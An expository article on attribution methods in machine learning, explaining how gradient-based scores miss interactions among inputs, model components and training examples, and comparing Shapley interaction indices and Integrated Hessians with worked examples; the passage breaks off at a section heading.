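# How first-order gradient attributions miss interactions among inputs, model components and training examples

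## What a first-order attribution computes and what it leaves out

An attribution method scores each of the things that may have contributed to a machine-learning model's output. These can be parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt; internal components, such as a language model's neurons or its attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text); or training examples. Separate research communities developed around these three cases, but Zhang, Han and colleagues argued in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that their methods share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they score. In all three cases, a *unit* is whatever receives a score.

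The attribution methods that need the least compute use a gradient, which is the slope of the output as a unit changes by a tiny amount. They extend that slope in a straight line to estimate the effect of removing the unit, without running the experiment. For several units, they add the individual estimates. These estimates go wrong wherever one unit's effect depends on another.

### The direct experiments and their cost

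The direct way to measure an input's effect is to mask it. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with grey squares and recorded how the prediction changed, a method called Occlusion. The grey square is a *baseline*, the reference value that represents a unit's absence. Each masked unit requires one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), so testing every pixel separately in a small image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 passes.

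For components, the direct experiment is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the values that its components compute along the way. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The method is hard to scale because each component tested needs its own forward pass for every pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (each neuron counts once per token position).

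For training data, the direct experiment is to retrain the model without the example and compare. This takes by far the most compute of the three, and nobody can do it for each document in a real pretraining corpus. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of deleting 50 sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. It used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and averaged over 50 random seeds because training is noisy. Each seed required one full run and 50 runs with a sequence missing, for 2,550 training runs in all. Larger models are possible if the training is short. *dattri-LLM* (2026) replayed training 50 times on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the run it replayed was a single pass over 512 sequences of 128 tokens.

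Testing units in combination takes more computation than removing them one at a time, because *n* units form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible groups.

A backward pass avoids nearly all of this. It computes the slope of one output with respect to every quantity inside the model at once, using about as much compute as a few forward passes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses it to approximate activation patching, scoring all the components on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. Gradients reduce the computation for training data just as much. One configuration of LoRIF, which stores compressed gradients, took about 18 minutes to process about 233,000 training examples for GPT-2 small. It then scored a batch of 487 test queries against all of them in about three seconds.

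### One formula for three settings

Write *f* for the output of interest. Unit *i* has the value *xᵢ* now and would have the value *xᵢ′* if it were absent, so removing it means a change of δᵢ = *xᵢ′* − *xᵢ*. A *first-order attribution* is the slope times the change:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

For inputs, *xᵢ* is a pixel or a coordinate of a word's embedding. For components, *xᵢ* is a component's activation on one prompt and *xᵢ′* is its activation on the other, and the formula becomes *attribution patching*, or AtP. For training data, *xᵢ* is the weight of an example in the training objective, and deleting the example changes this weight from one to zero. The first-order estimate of the effect is the influence function, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) summarizes as linearizing the effect of upweighting an example around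 the trained parameters.

So attributions to inputs, components and training examples share one form, although for training examples *f* includes an entire training run. Patching an early attention head also changes what later heads compute, so head activations can't all be varied independently the way pixels can. We can instead treat the imposed changes as the variables, with zero meaning no intervention.

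What does the straight line leave out? A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by using its derivatives there, gives the answer. For several units that change together, the expansion to second order is

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\underbrace{\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i}_{\text{first-order}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2}_{\text{own-curvature}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j}_{\text{cross}}+R .$$

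Here *gᵢ* is the slope for unit *i*, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry *Hᵢⱼ* is the rate at which the slope for unit *i* changes as unit *j* changes. *R* contains all terms of third order and above. The *own-curvature terms* each involve one unit and measure how much that unit's slope changes as the unit itself changes. The *cross terms* each involve two different units. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) makes the same split for input features and calls the two kinds "independent" and "interactive". An own-curvature term can clearly be assigned to its one unit, but a cross term belongs to two units jointly, so dividing it between them requires choosing a rule.

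Many units are vectors (an attention head's output has dozens of coordinates or more), in which case *Hᵢᵢ* and *Hᵢⱼ* are blocks of the matrix and the terms become ½δᵢᵀ*Hᵢᵢ*δᵢ and δᵢᵀ*Hᵢⱼ*δⱼ. Whether a term counts as curvature or interaction therefore depends on how the units are defined. The cross term between two separately scored neurons becomes part of a single unit's curvature if the neurons are merged. Networks built from ReLU functions, which are flat below zero and straight above it, have kinks where derivatives do not exist. Deng and colleagues substitute a smoothed version of the function, so the expansion describes such networks only approximately.

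The practical reason for dropping cross terms is that there are so many of them, roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁸ for the 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the Chinchilla example.

### Two gates

The smallest examples have two units, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The output of an AND gate is *f* = *ab*, which is 1 only if both units are present. We start from the point (1,1) and remove both.

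The slope for *a* is *b* and the slope for *b* is *a*, and both equal 1 here. Each variable changes by −1, so the gradients predict that the output will drop by 2. The output actually falls from 1 to 0, a drop of 1.

An OR gate, *f* = *a* + *b* − *ab*, is 1 if either unit is present. The slope for *a* is 1 − *b*, which is 0 at (1,1), and the slope for *b* is also 0 there. The gradients therefore predict that removing both units won't change *f*, but *f* actually drops from 1 to 0.

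| | AND: *f* = *ab* | OR: *f* = *a* + *b* − *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| Drop predicted by the gradients, both units removed | 2 | 0 |
| Exact drop when *a* alone goes; when *b* alone goes | 1; 1 | 0; 0 |
| Sum of those exact drops | 2 | 0 |
| Correction from the cross term | −1 | +1 |
| Prediction with the cross term | 1 | 1 |
| True drop, both units removed | 1 | 1 |

Adding the cross term makes both predictions exact. For AND, the mixed second derivative is +1 and the product of the two changes is (−1)(−1) = 1, so the term adds 1 to the prediction. For OR, the derivative is −1, so the term subtracts 1. No other correction is needed because the own-curvature terms are zero and neither function has any third-order part.

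The middle rows of the table contain no gradients. If we remove each unit by a real intervention, measure each effect perfectly and add the two effects, we still make the same two mistakes as the gradient method, so better measurement of single units would not help.

Starting with both units absent and restoring them only swaps the errors between the two gates. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring units denoising and removing them noising. At (0,0) the slopes for AND are both 0 and the slopes for OR are both 1, so the gradients now predict a gain of 0 for AND and 2 for OR. This matches Heimersheim and Nanda's advice that, when patching one component at a time, noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and misses those of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse.

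Real language models seem to contain both structures. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They sorted the connections between components into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, in which the effects simply add. Then they removed one or two connections into the same receiving component, repeated this 30 times for each receiver, and measured how much the output distribution changed. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one at AND gates, and much more at ADDER gates. At OR gates, removing one connection did little. This last result is not very surprising, because Chen and colleagues had assigned connections to gates according to which direction of patching detected them. The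 comparison of one removal with two is better evidence. They also found that the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. A model's ability to compensate for a lost component is called self-repair.

Their analysis also distinguishes gradient methods from some slower ones. A greedy search that removes connections one at a time, restoring a connection only if its removal changes something, will find part of an OR gate because the second connection becomes essential once the first is gone. A linear estimate computed at the intact model misses the gate entirely.

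### Two errors that look alike

A wrong first-order estimate can thus contain two different errors, and a correction for one may do nothing for the other.

The *slope error* comes from extending one unit's slope over a large change, and it can occur without a second unit to interact with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope at the input is zero, so the unit gets a score of zero, although replacing it with the baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0. Adding the own-curvature term doesn't correct the error, because the bend is at *x* = 1 and every derivative at *x* = 2 is zero.

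The *additivity error* comes from treating a group's effect as the sum of its units' individual effects. The AND and OR gates show this error in isolation because both functions are linear in each unit when the other is held fixed.

Comparing scores with real interventions on single units measures the slope error but not the additivity error. A method could pass every such test on the AND gate and still be wrong by a factor of two about the pair's joint effect. Much of the recent work on components makes only this kind of comparison. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for one patched component as ½δᵀ*H*δ plus a remainder, where *H* covers that component alone. They note that joint patches add cross terms, but omit them because they do not affect a ranking of components patched one at a time, which is a fair reason if only the ranking matters. One variant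 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) estimates each component's own curvature by perturbing all components at once in random directions, and treats the cross terms only as noise to be averaged out.

Data attribution has the same divide. Retraining without one example, as in the LoRIF and dattri-LLM experiments above, tests the effect of that example alone. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that methods based on first-order influence functions score a group by adding up its members' scores. This assumes that the members' effects are additive, and testing that assumption requires removing groups and retraining. The linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark, does a version of this by measuring how well attributions predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

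### Order of the expansion, order of the explanation

In this literature, "second-order method" can refer to the order of the expansion or the order of the explanation. The *order of the expansion* is how many derivatives the calculation takes with respect to the units. The *order of the explanation* is how many units a single score can describe. A score for each unit is a first-order explanation whatever the order of the expansion, and a score for each pair is a second-order explanation.

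Influence functions can be called first-order or second-order, depending on which variables are considered. Zhang and colleagues reasonably list them under second-order gradient techniques, because the calculation uses the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters. But the units of attribution here are the training examples, and the estimate is linear in their weights, with one number per example.

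The opposite case also exists: a second-order explanation with no derivatives in it. For two units, compute

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0).$$

This quantity, the *interaction*, is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. It equals +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for any plain sum. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved that it equals the sum of the Taylor terms of every order that involve exactly those units, provided the expansion starts from the baseline. Their account also explains the numbers in the table. Removing units one at a time assigns the whole interaction to every unit involved, so a sum over two units counts it twice.

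*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, is where the two meanings of order come furthest apart. It averages the slope along the straight path from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral, with one gradient calculation at each point. Because the method uses gradients along the whole path, it corrects the slope error in the flat example and gives the unit its full score of 1. It also guarantees *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. It therefore gets the total right for the AND and OR gates too.

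But the individual scores include the interaction's effect without showing that there was an interaction. For AND, the slope for *a* along the path is α, which averages to ½. For OR, it is 1 − α, which also averages to ½. Both gates therefore give each unit a score of ½, as does the function (*a* + *b*)/2, which has no interaction. A reader can't tell from the scores (½, ½) whether both units are required, either one is enough, or each contributes independently.

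How to divide a joint effect is partly a matter of convention. For example, the function min(*x₁*, *x₂*) returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the entire change in output to *x₁*, whereas the Shapley value, which averages a unit's effect over all orders of adding the units, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each such proof fixes the class of attribution methods and the path in advance, which limits how far the axioms narrow the choice. All of these proofs concern how to assign one number to each unit. Sundararajan and colleagues left open whether one number per unit is enough, writing in their conclusion that they had not addressed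 interactions between input features.

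## Inputs that matter only together: Shapley interaction indices

The functions *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃* and *x₁* + 2*x₂x₃* both rise from 0 to 3 when every input changes from a baseline of 0 to 1. In the first function, each input adds 1 regardless of the others, while in the second, *x₂* and *x₃* add nothing separately and 2 together. As with the AND and OR gates, integrated gradients gives both functions the same scores, here (1, 1, 1).

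*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduced an index that scores pairs and larger groups of inputs as well as single inputs. This index and its two main alternatives all extend the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. All three are computed by masking inputs and running the model, without gradients, so they avoid the error of approximating the model by its slope. The remaining difficulty is how to divide a joint effect.

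### The Shapley value and what it hides

Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when the inputs in the set *S* have their real values and all the others are at the baseline. Add the *n* inputs one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when input *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of this change over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

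Here *N* is the set of all inputs and *T* is the set of those that arrived before *i*. In *x₁* + 2*x₂x₃*, adding *x₂* changes the output by 2 if *x₃* has already been added and by 0 if it hasn't. *x₃* comes first in half of the orders, so *x₂* contributes 1 on average. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 1, 1) for both functions, the same as the integrated gradients.

The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring inputs that meets these four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change in output (efficiency, also called completeness). Inputs that play identical roles must score the same (symmetry). An input that never changes the output must score zero (dummy). The scores for a sum of two functions must be the sums of their scores (linearity). None of these conditions requires the scores to reveal interactions.

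In some cases, every input's Shapley value is zero even though the output depends on the inputs. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives a function that outputs 1 if *x₁* is the only input present, or if *x₂* and *x₃* are present without *x₁*, and 0 otherwise. Each input's positive and negative contributions cancel because keeping any set of inputs gives the same output as keeping all the others instead. Functions with this symmetry always have Shapley values of zero. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this fact to save computation by fitting only the remaining, "odd" part of a model's behavior.

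### Scoring a pair

The basic measurement for a pair is the discrete second difference:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

With *T* empty, this is the interaction computed earlier for the AND and OR gates. With three or more inputs, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present. Suppose a function outputs 1 if at least two of three inputs are present. Then *x₁* and *x₂* form an AND gate when *x₃* is absent, with a second difference of +1, and an OR gate when *x₃* is present, with a second difference of −1. A single score for the pair has to average over these contexts, and more than one way of averaging is reasonable.

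The oldest of the three indices is the *Shapley interaction index*, in the general form that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave it in 1999. For a pair, it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T),$$

and for a single input it is the ordinary Shapley value. It satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy, but not efficiency. It can't, since the single scores already add up to the whole change before any pair scores are included. In place of efficiency, Grabisch and Roubens required a recursive rule: the score for *i* and *j* is the Shapley value of *i* when *j* is always present, minus its Shapley value when *j* is always absent.

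The *Shapley-Taylor index* of Dhamdhere and colleagues restores efficiency. The user first fixes the order of the explanation. At order two, the scores are

$$I_i=v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing),\qquad I_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

When pairs of inputs also receive scores, the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency conditions allow many indices. Dhamdhere and colleagues added a fifth condition, interaction distribution, to single one out. Under this condition, a pure interaction among several inputs contributes nothing to the scores of groups smaller than both the interaction and the chosen order. At order two, a three-way interaction is therefore divided entirely among pairs of those inputs.

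Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, objected that this condition is less natural than the original four, and that it overloads the largest groups. They started from another property of the Shapley values, which are also the coefficients of the best additive approximation to *v* under a particular weighting of the sets. *Faith-Shap* adds pair terms to the same regression, choosing the scores *E* that minimize

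$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-E_\varnothing-\sum_{i\in S}E_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}E_{ij}\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

with an exact fit required when all inputs are absent and when all are present. Among indices that come from a regression like this, it is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

All three indices give the pair (*x₂*, *x₃*) a score of 2 in *x₁* + 2*x₂x₃* and 0 in the plain sum, so they distinguish the two functions even though their Shapley values are the same. The indices differ from one another once more than two inputs interact.

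### One product, three answers

The simplest such function is *x₁x₂x₃*, which outputs 1 only if all three inputs are present. An order-two index has no term for the three-way interaction, so the interaction affects the lower-order scores instead. The second difference for any pair is 0 when the third input is absent and 1 when it is present. With three inputs, the Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally, which gives each pair ½. Shapley-Taylor gives the first context a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so each pair gets ⅓. The last three columns below show the output predicted by adding the scores of all the single inputs and pairs present.

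| Order-two scores for *x₁x₂x₃* | Each single | Each pair | Sum with one input present | Sum with two present | Sum with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| True output | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction scores sum to 2.5, although the output is 1. Shapley-Taylor is exact for each single input but off by ⅓ for every pair. Faith-Shap is off by ⅙ on each of the six partial sets, and its total squared error over them is half that of Shapley-Taylor.

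The pair scores differ because the indices weight contexts differently. Suppose that each of the other inputs is present with probability *t*. Tsai and colleagues describe each index as an average of the expected second difference over *t* from 0 to 1, with its own weights. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of *t* equally. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − *t*), which gives more weight to contexts near the baseline, and Faith-Shap uses 6*t*(1 − *t*), which gives more weight to contexts where about half of the inputs are present. For this product, the expected second difference is *t*, the probability that the third input is present, so the averages are ½, ⅓ and ½. The first and last happen to agree because there are three inputs. For a product of ten inputs, the pair scores are 0.111 for the Shapley interaction index, 0.022 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.055 for Faith-Shap.

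I would use the three indices for different purposes. The Shapley interaction index measures how much the presence of one input changes another's Shapley value, so it suits checking whether two inputs complement or replace each other. Its scores are not meant to be added up. Shapley-Taylor divides the total change among groups, and its lower-order scores are exact effects measured from the baseline. Faith-Shap is for predicting the model's output on partly masked inputs, but its scores for single inputs lose their plain meaning. In *x₁x₂x₃*, for example, adding an input never lowers the output, yet every input scores −⅙.

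A compromise restores efficiency by subtracting half of each pair's Shapley interaction score from the Shapley values of its two members. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered it for *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃* + *c·x₁x₂x₃* and objected that the single scores can turn negative. They give these scores as 1 − *c*/3, but their definition yields 1 − *c*/6, the same as Faith-Shap. The objection still holds, but only for *c* above 6 rather than 3. The n-Shapley values, a later family described in *InstaSHAP* (2025), also modify the Shapley interaction index to recover efficiency.

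Each camp has an example on which the other's index does badly, and Dhamdhere and colleagues used the majority vote. With three inputs, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, because the AND and OR contexts cancel, and gives the triple −2. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single 0, which seems right for a function that depends entirely on combinations. Faith-Shap, which came later, does no better here than the Shapley interaction index. At order two it gives each single ⅓ and each pair 0, the same scores it gives the average (*x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃*)/3. Pair scores can therefore mislead in the same way as first-order scores. A zero pair score means only that there is no interaction "on average", as *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) puts it.

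Tsai and colleagues give the example of a team of eleven people. Each member adds 1 to the output and friction between each pair subtracts 0.1, except that one person working alone produces nothing. A sensible pair score would be about −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, which has the wrong sign, because it scores each person only by what they add to an empty team and assigns the rest of the full team's output to the pairs. If friction subtracts 0.2 per pair, the full team produces 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although teams of two to ten people all produce something.

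The evidence from real models is mostly anecdotal. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a network that rates the sentiment of movie reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", an interaction that captures the negation amounted to 0.778 of the total change in output. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model's predictions on similar reviews. They found that "never" and "forgot" each lowered the predicted sentiment, while their pair score was strongly positive, at 0.818. These results make sense, but both teams chose the examples because they were interesting.

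### What existing attribution methods do with interactions

Most people who use attribution still want one number per input, so it matters what the common methods do with the interactions they don't report. The 2023 framework of Deng and colleagues answers this for fourteen methods. They prove that each method's score for input *i* is a weighted sum

$$a_i=\sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S),$$

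where ψ(*j*) is the effect of input *j* alone and *J*(*S*) is the pure interaction of the group *S*. The methods differ only in their weights. Their example of a single interaction is the term *x₁*²*x₂x₃*². With a baseline of 0 and every input at 1, its value is 1, and four common methods score it as follows.

| Method | *x₁* | *x₂* | *x₃* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
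| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Integrated gradients divides the interaction in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Deng and colleagues suggest that the equal division may suit images better, because integrated gradients tends to give a larger share of an interaction to pixels with large values, such as white ones.

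They class gradient times input as a method that keeps only each input's own first-order term and drops all interactions. This is correct for an expansion around the input. But if the interaction is measured from the baseline, the gradient at the input already includes it, and adding the scores counts it repeatedly (five times in the table). The same error doubled the predicted drop for the AND gate.

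The framework has three principles for a faithful division. First, the expansion that a method implicitly explains should account for nearly all of the output. Second, each effect should be divided only among the inputs involved in it. Third, the shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect. Gradient times input fails the first principle, as do two popular heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Another version of LRP and the related Deep Taylor method fail the second. Occlusion of single pixels fails the third, and occlusion of patches fails the second and third. Six of the fourteen methods pass all three, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

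Deng and colleagues compared their formulas with the actual scores of seven methods and found average discrepancies of at most 2.69%. They used small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and their baseline was a random perturbation of the input, which probably makes a second-order expansion more accurate than a black image would. Methods that satisfy all three principles usually predicted the effects of masking better, but they were only "a bit better on average" at locating objects in photographs. A method can also satisfy all three principles without revealing an interaction, as the (1, 1, 1) scores show.

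### The cost of testing combinations

Computing a single second difference takes four runs of the model. An exact index averages over every possible context, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. That is 32,768 runs for a sentence of 15 words and about a billion for 30. The number of scores also grows with the number of inputs and the size of the groups scored. With 100 inputs, there are 5,050 scores for single inputs and pairs, and 166,750 if triples are included.

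Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided this for text by using integrated gradients to choose a few influential words and then computing exact interactions among those. But this screening can miss inputs that matter only together. In the example from *Dimensions of Power*, integrated gradients on the natural continuous version of the function assigns zero to every input, so the screening step would discard all three.

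The alternative is to sample. On 15-word movie reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 model runs to estimate Faith-Shap pair scores to a set accuracy, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. On bank marketing data with 17 features, the numbers were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. Part of this advantage comes from the estimator, since they fitted Faith-Shap by regression and estimated the other two by sampling random orders.

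Later estimators have narrowed that difference. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier choice as one between speed and accuracy. SHAP-IQ reuses each sampled run for every interaction but gives noisy estimates, while KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression, which is accurate but requires many runs. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, masks random sets of inputs and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's output from which inputs are present. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly, which is fast because two inputs can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same path from root to leaf. An optional last step uses the sampled runs to estimate the interactions the trees missed.

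Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, another tree-based method, and it scales to more than 1,000 inputs. The optional correction scales much less well because its variance, for interactions of up to *k* inputs, can grow like *n*ᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For triples among 1,000 inputs, it would need far more than a million runs. Without the correction, the scores are computed from the trees alone, so their accuracy depends on how closely the trees approximate the model.

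Such estimates are also hard to check on large inputs. Thies and colleagues computed exact answers by brute force only up to 25 inputs. Beyond that, they relied mostly on models whose structure makes exact answers computable, such as decision trees. They acknowledge that this choice might favor a method built on trees, but ProxySHAP kept its lead on other kinds of models. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, no exact answers exist for the 60 to 72 image patches and words involved, so they tested whether the scores predicted what happened when they inserted or deleted them. ProxySHAP again did best.

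Other recent work gains speed by assuming more about the input. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) explain predictions about molecules with a surrogate model whose structure follows the molecule's graph. Once the surrogate is trained, they can calculate interactions of any order without running the original model again. *PolySHAP* (2026) instead fits interaction terms and combines them into Shapley values for individual inputs, which are more accurate than those from a purely additive fit.

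### Does the choice of baseline decide the answer?

The result also depends on how the user represents an absent input, a more basic objection that better estimators don't resolve. Consider *x₁x₂* with both inputs fixed at 1 and only the baseline changing. With a baseline of 0, each input alone scores 0 and the pair scores 1. With a baseline of ½, all three scores are ¼. With a baseline of −1, each input alone scores −2 and the pair scores 4. The 2021 version of Deng and colleagues' framework included unbiased baseline selection among its principles, but none of the later version's three principles covers the baseline.

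Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, reply that these are answers to different questions. Functional ANOVA, a statistical technique, splits a function into a constant, an effect for each input, an effect for each pair and so on. The split depends on how one fills in the missing inputs, and they distinguish three options. A *baseline* split uses fixed values, and they prove that it gives exactly the Taylor interactions of Deng and colleagues. A *marginal* split averages over values drawn from the data, regardless of the inputs that are present. A *conditional* split averages only over values that are plausible given those inputs.

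Conditional averaging can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model is *x₁* + *x₂*, where the inputs are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. At the point (1, 1), knowing either input alone gives an expected value of 0.9 for the other, so the expected output is 1.9. Each input alone therefore scores 1.9, and the pair's interaction score is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −1.8, although the model only adds its inputs. In a related experiment with four correlated inputs, Fumagalli and colleagues found that an input irrelevant to the target received as large an effect as the three relevant ones. Conditional scores reflect both the data and the model, which is useful for some purposes but misleading for finding out what the model computes. Marginal averaging avoids this problem but runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

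They treat the choice of index in the same way, as a decision about how much of the higher-order interactions to include. A *pure* effect is measured with all other inputs absent, a *full* effect is measured with all others present, and a *partial* effect is averaged over contexts, as in the Shapley indices. For a pair in *x₁x₂x₃*, the pure interaction is 0 and the full one is 1, and the ⅓ and ½ from the table fall between them.

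The choice between pure, partial and full effects can change the sign of even a single word's score. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive because "but" had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". This is a good reason to report pair scores and to state which effect each score measures. The example doesn't show which baseline to use, and a regression like Faith-Shap's can't either, because the baseline determines the outputs the regression fits.

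## Second derivatives along a path: Integrated Hessians

Shapley interaction indices require many runs of the model on masked inputs. The mixed second derivatives in the Hessian also measure interactions, but like the gradient, the Hessian at a single point doesn't capture how the model's output curves elsewhere. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) therefore averages second derivatives along the straight path from the baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does with first derivatives. This method, Integrated Hessians, scores every pair of inputs and each input individually.

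### Integrated gradients applied to itself

The integrated-gradients score of input *i*, φᵢ(*x*), is itself a function of the inputs, so we can apply integrated gradients to it. The Integrated Hessians score Γᵢⱼ = φⱼ(φᵢ) is the contribution of input *j* to the score of input *i*.

For two different inputs, first differentiate φᵢ with respect to *xⱼ*:

$$\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

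The factor α appears because moving *xⱼ* moves a point at fraction α of the path by only α times as much. Next, average this slope over a second path from the baseline to the input. At fraction β of that path, *xᵢ* − *xᵢ′* shrinks to β times its full length, and the inner point becomes *x′* + αβ(*x* − *x′*). Multiplying by *xⱼ* − *xⱼ′* gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

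When *i* = *j*, the variable *xᵢ* appears both inside the integral and in the factor in front of it. The product rule therefore adds a term with a first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii}=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta+(x_i-x_i')^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta ,$$

with both derivatives taken at the same points as before.

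The scores satisfy extended versions of the axioms for integrated gradients:

- *Interaction completeness:* all the entries add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). Each row also adds up to that input's integrated-gradients score.
- *Self-completeness:* if an input interacts with no other, its diagonal entry equals its integrated-gradients score.
- *Interaction sensitivity:* if only two inputs differ from the baseline, their diagonal entries plus twice their pair entry account for the whole change, and all other entries are zero.
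- *Linearity:* the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores.
- *Implementation invariance:* two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Symmetry preservation:* interchangeable inputs with equal values and baselines interact equally with any other input.
- *Interaction symmetry:* Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ.

Where no single baseline is natural, a variant called Expected Hessians averages over baselines from the training data.

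### Half of a pure interaction lands on the diagonal

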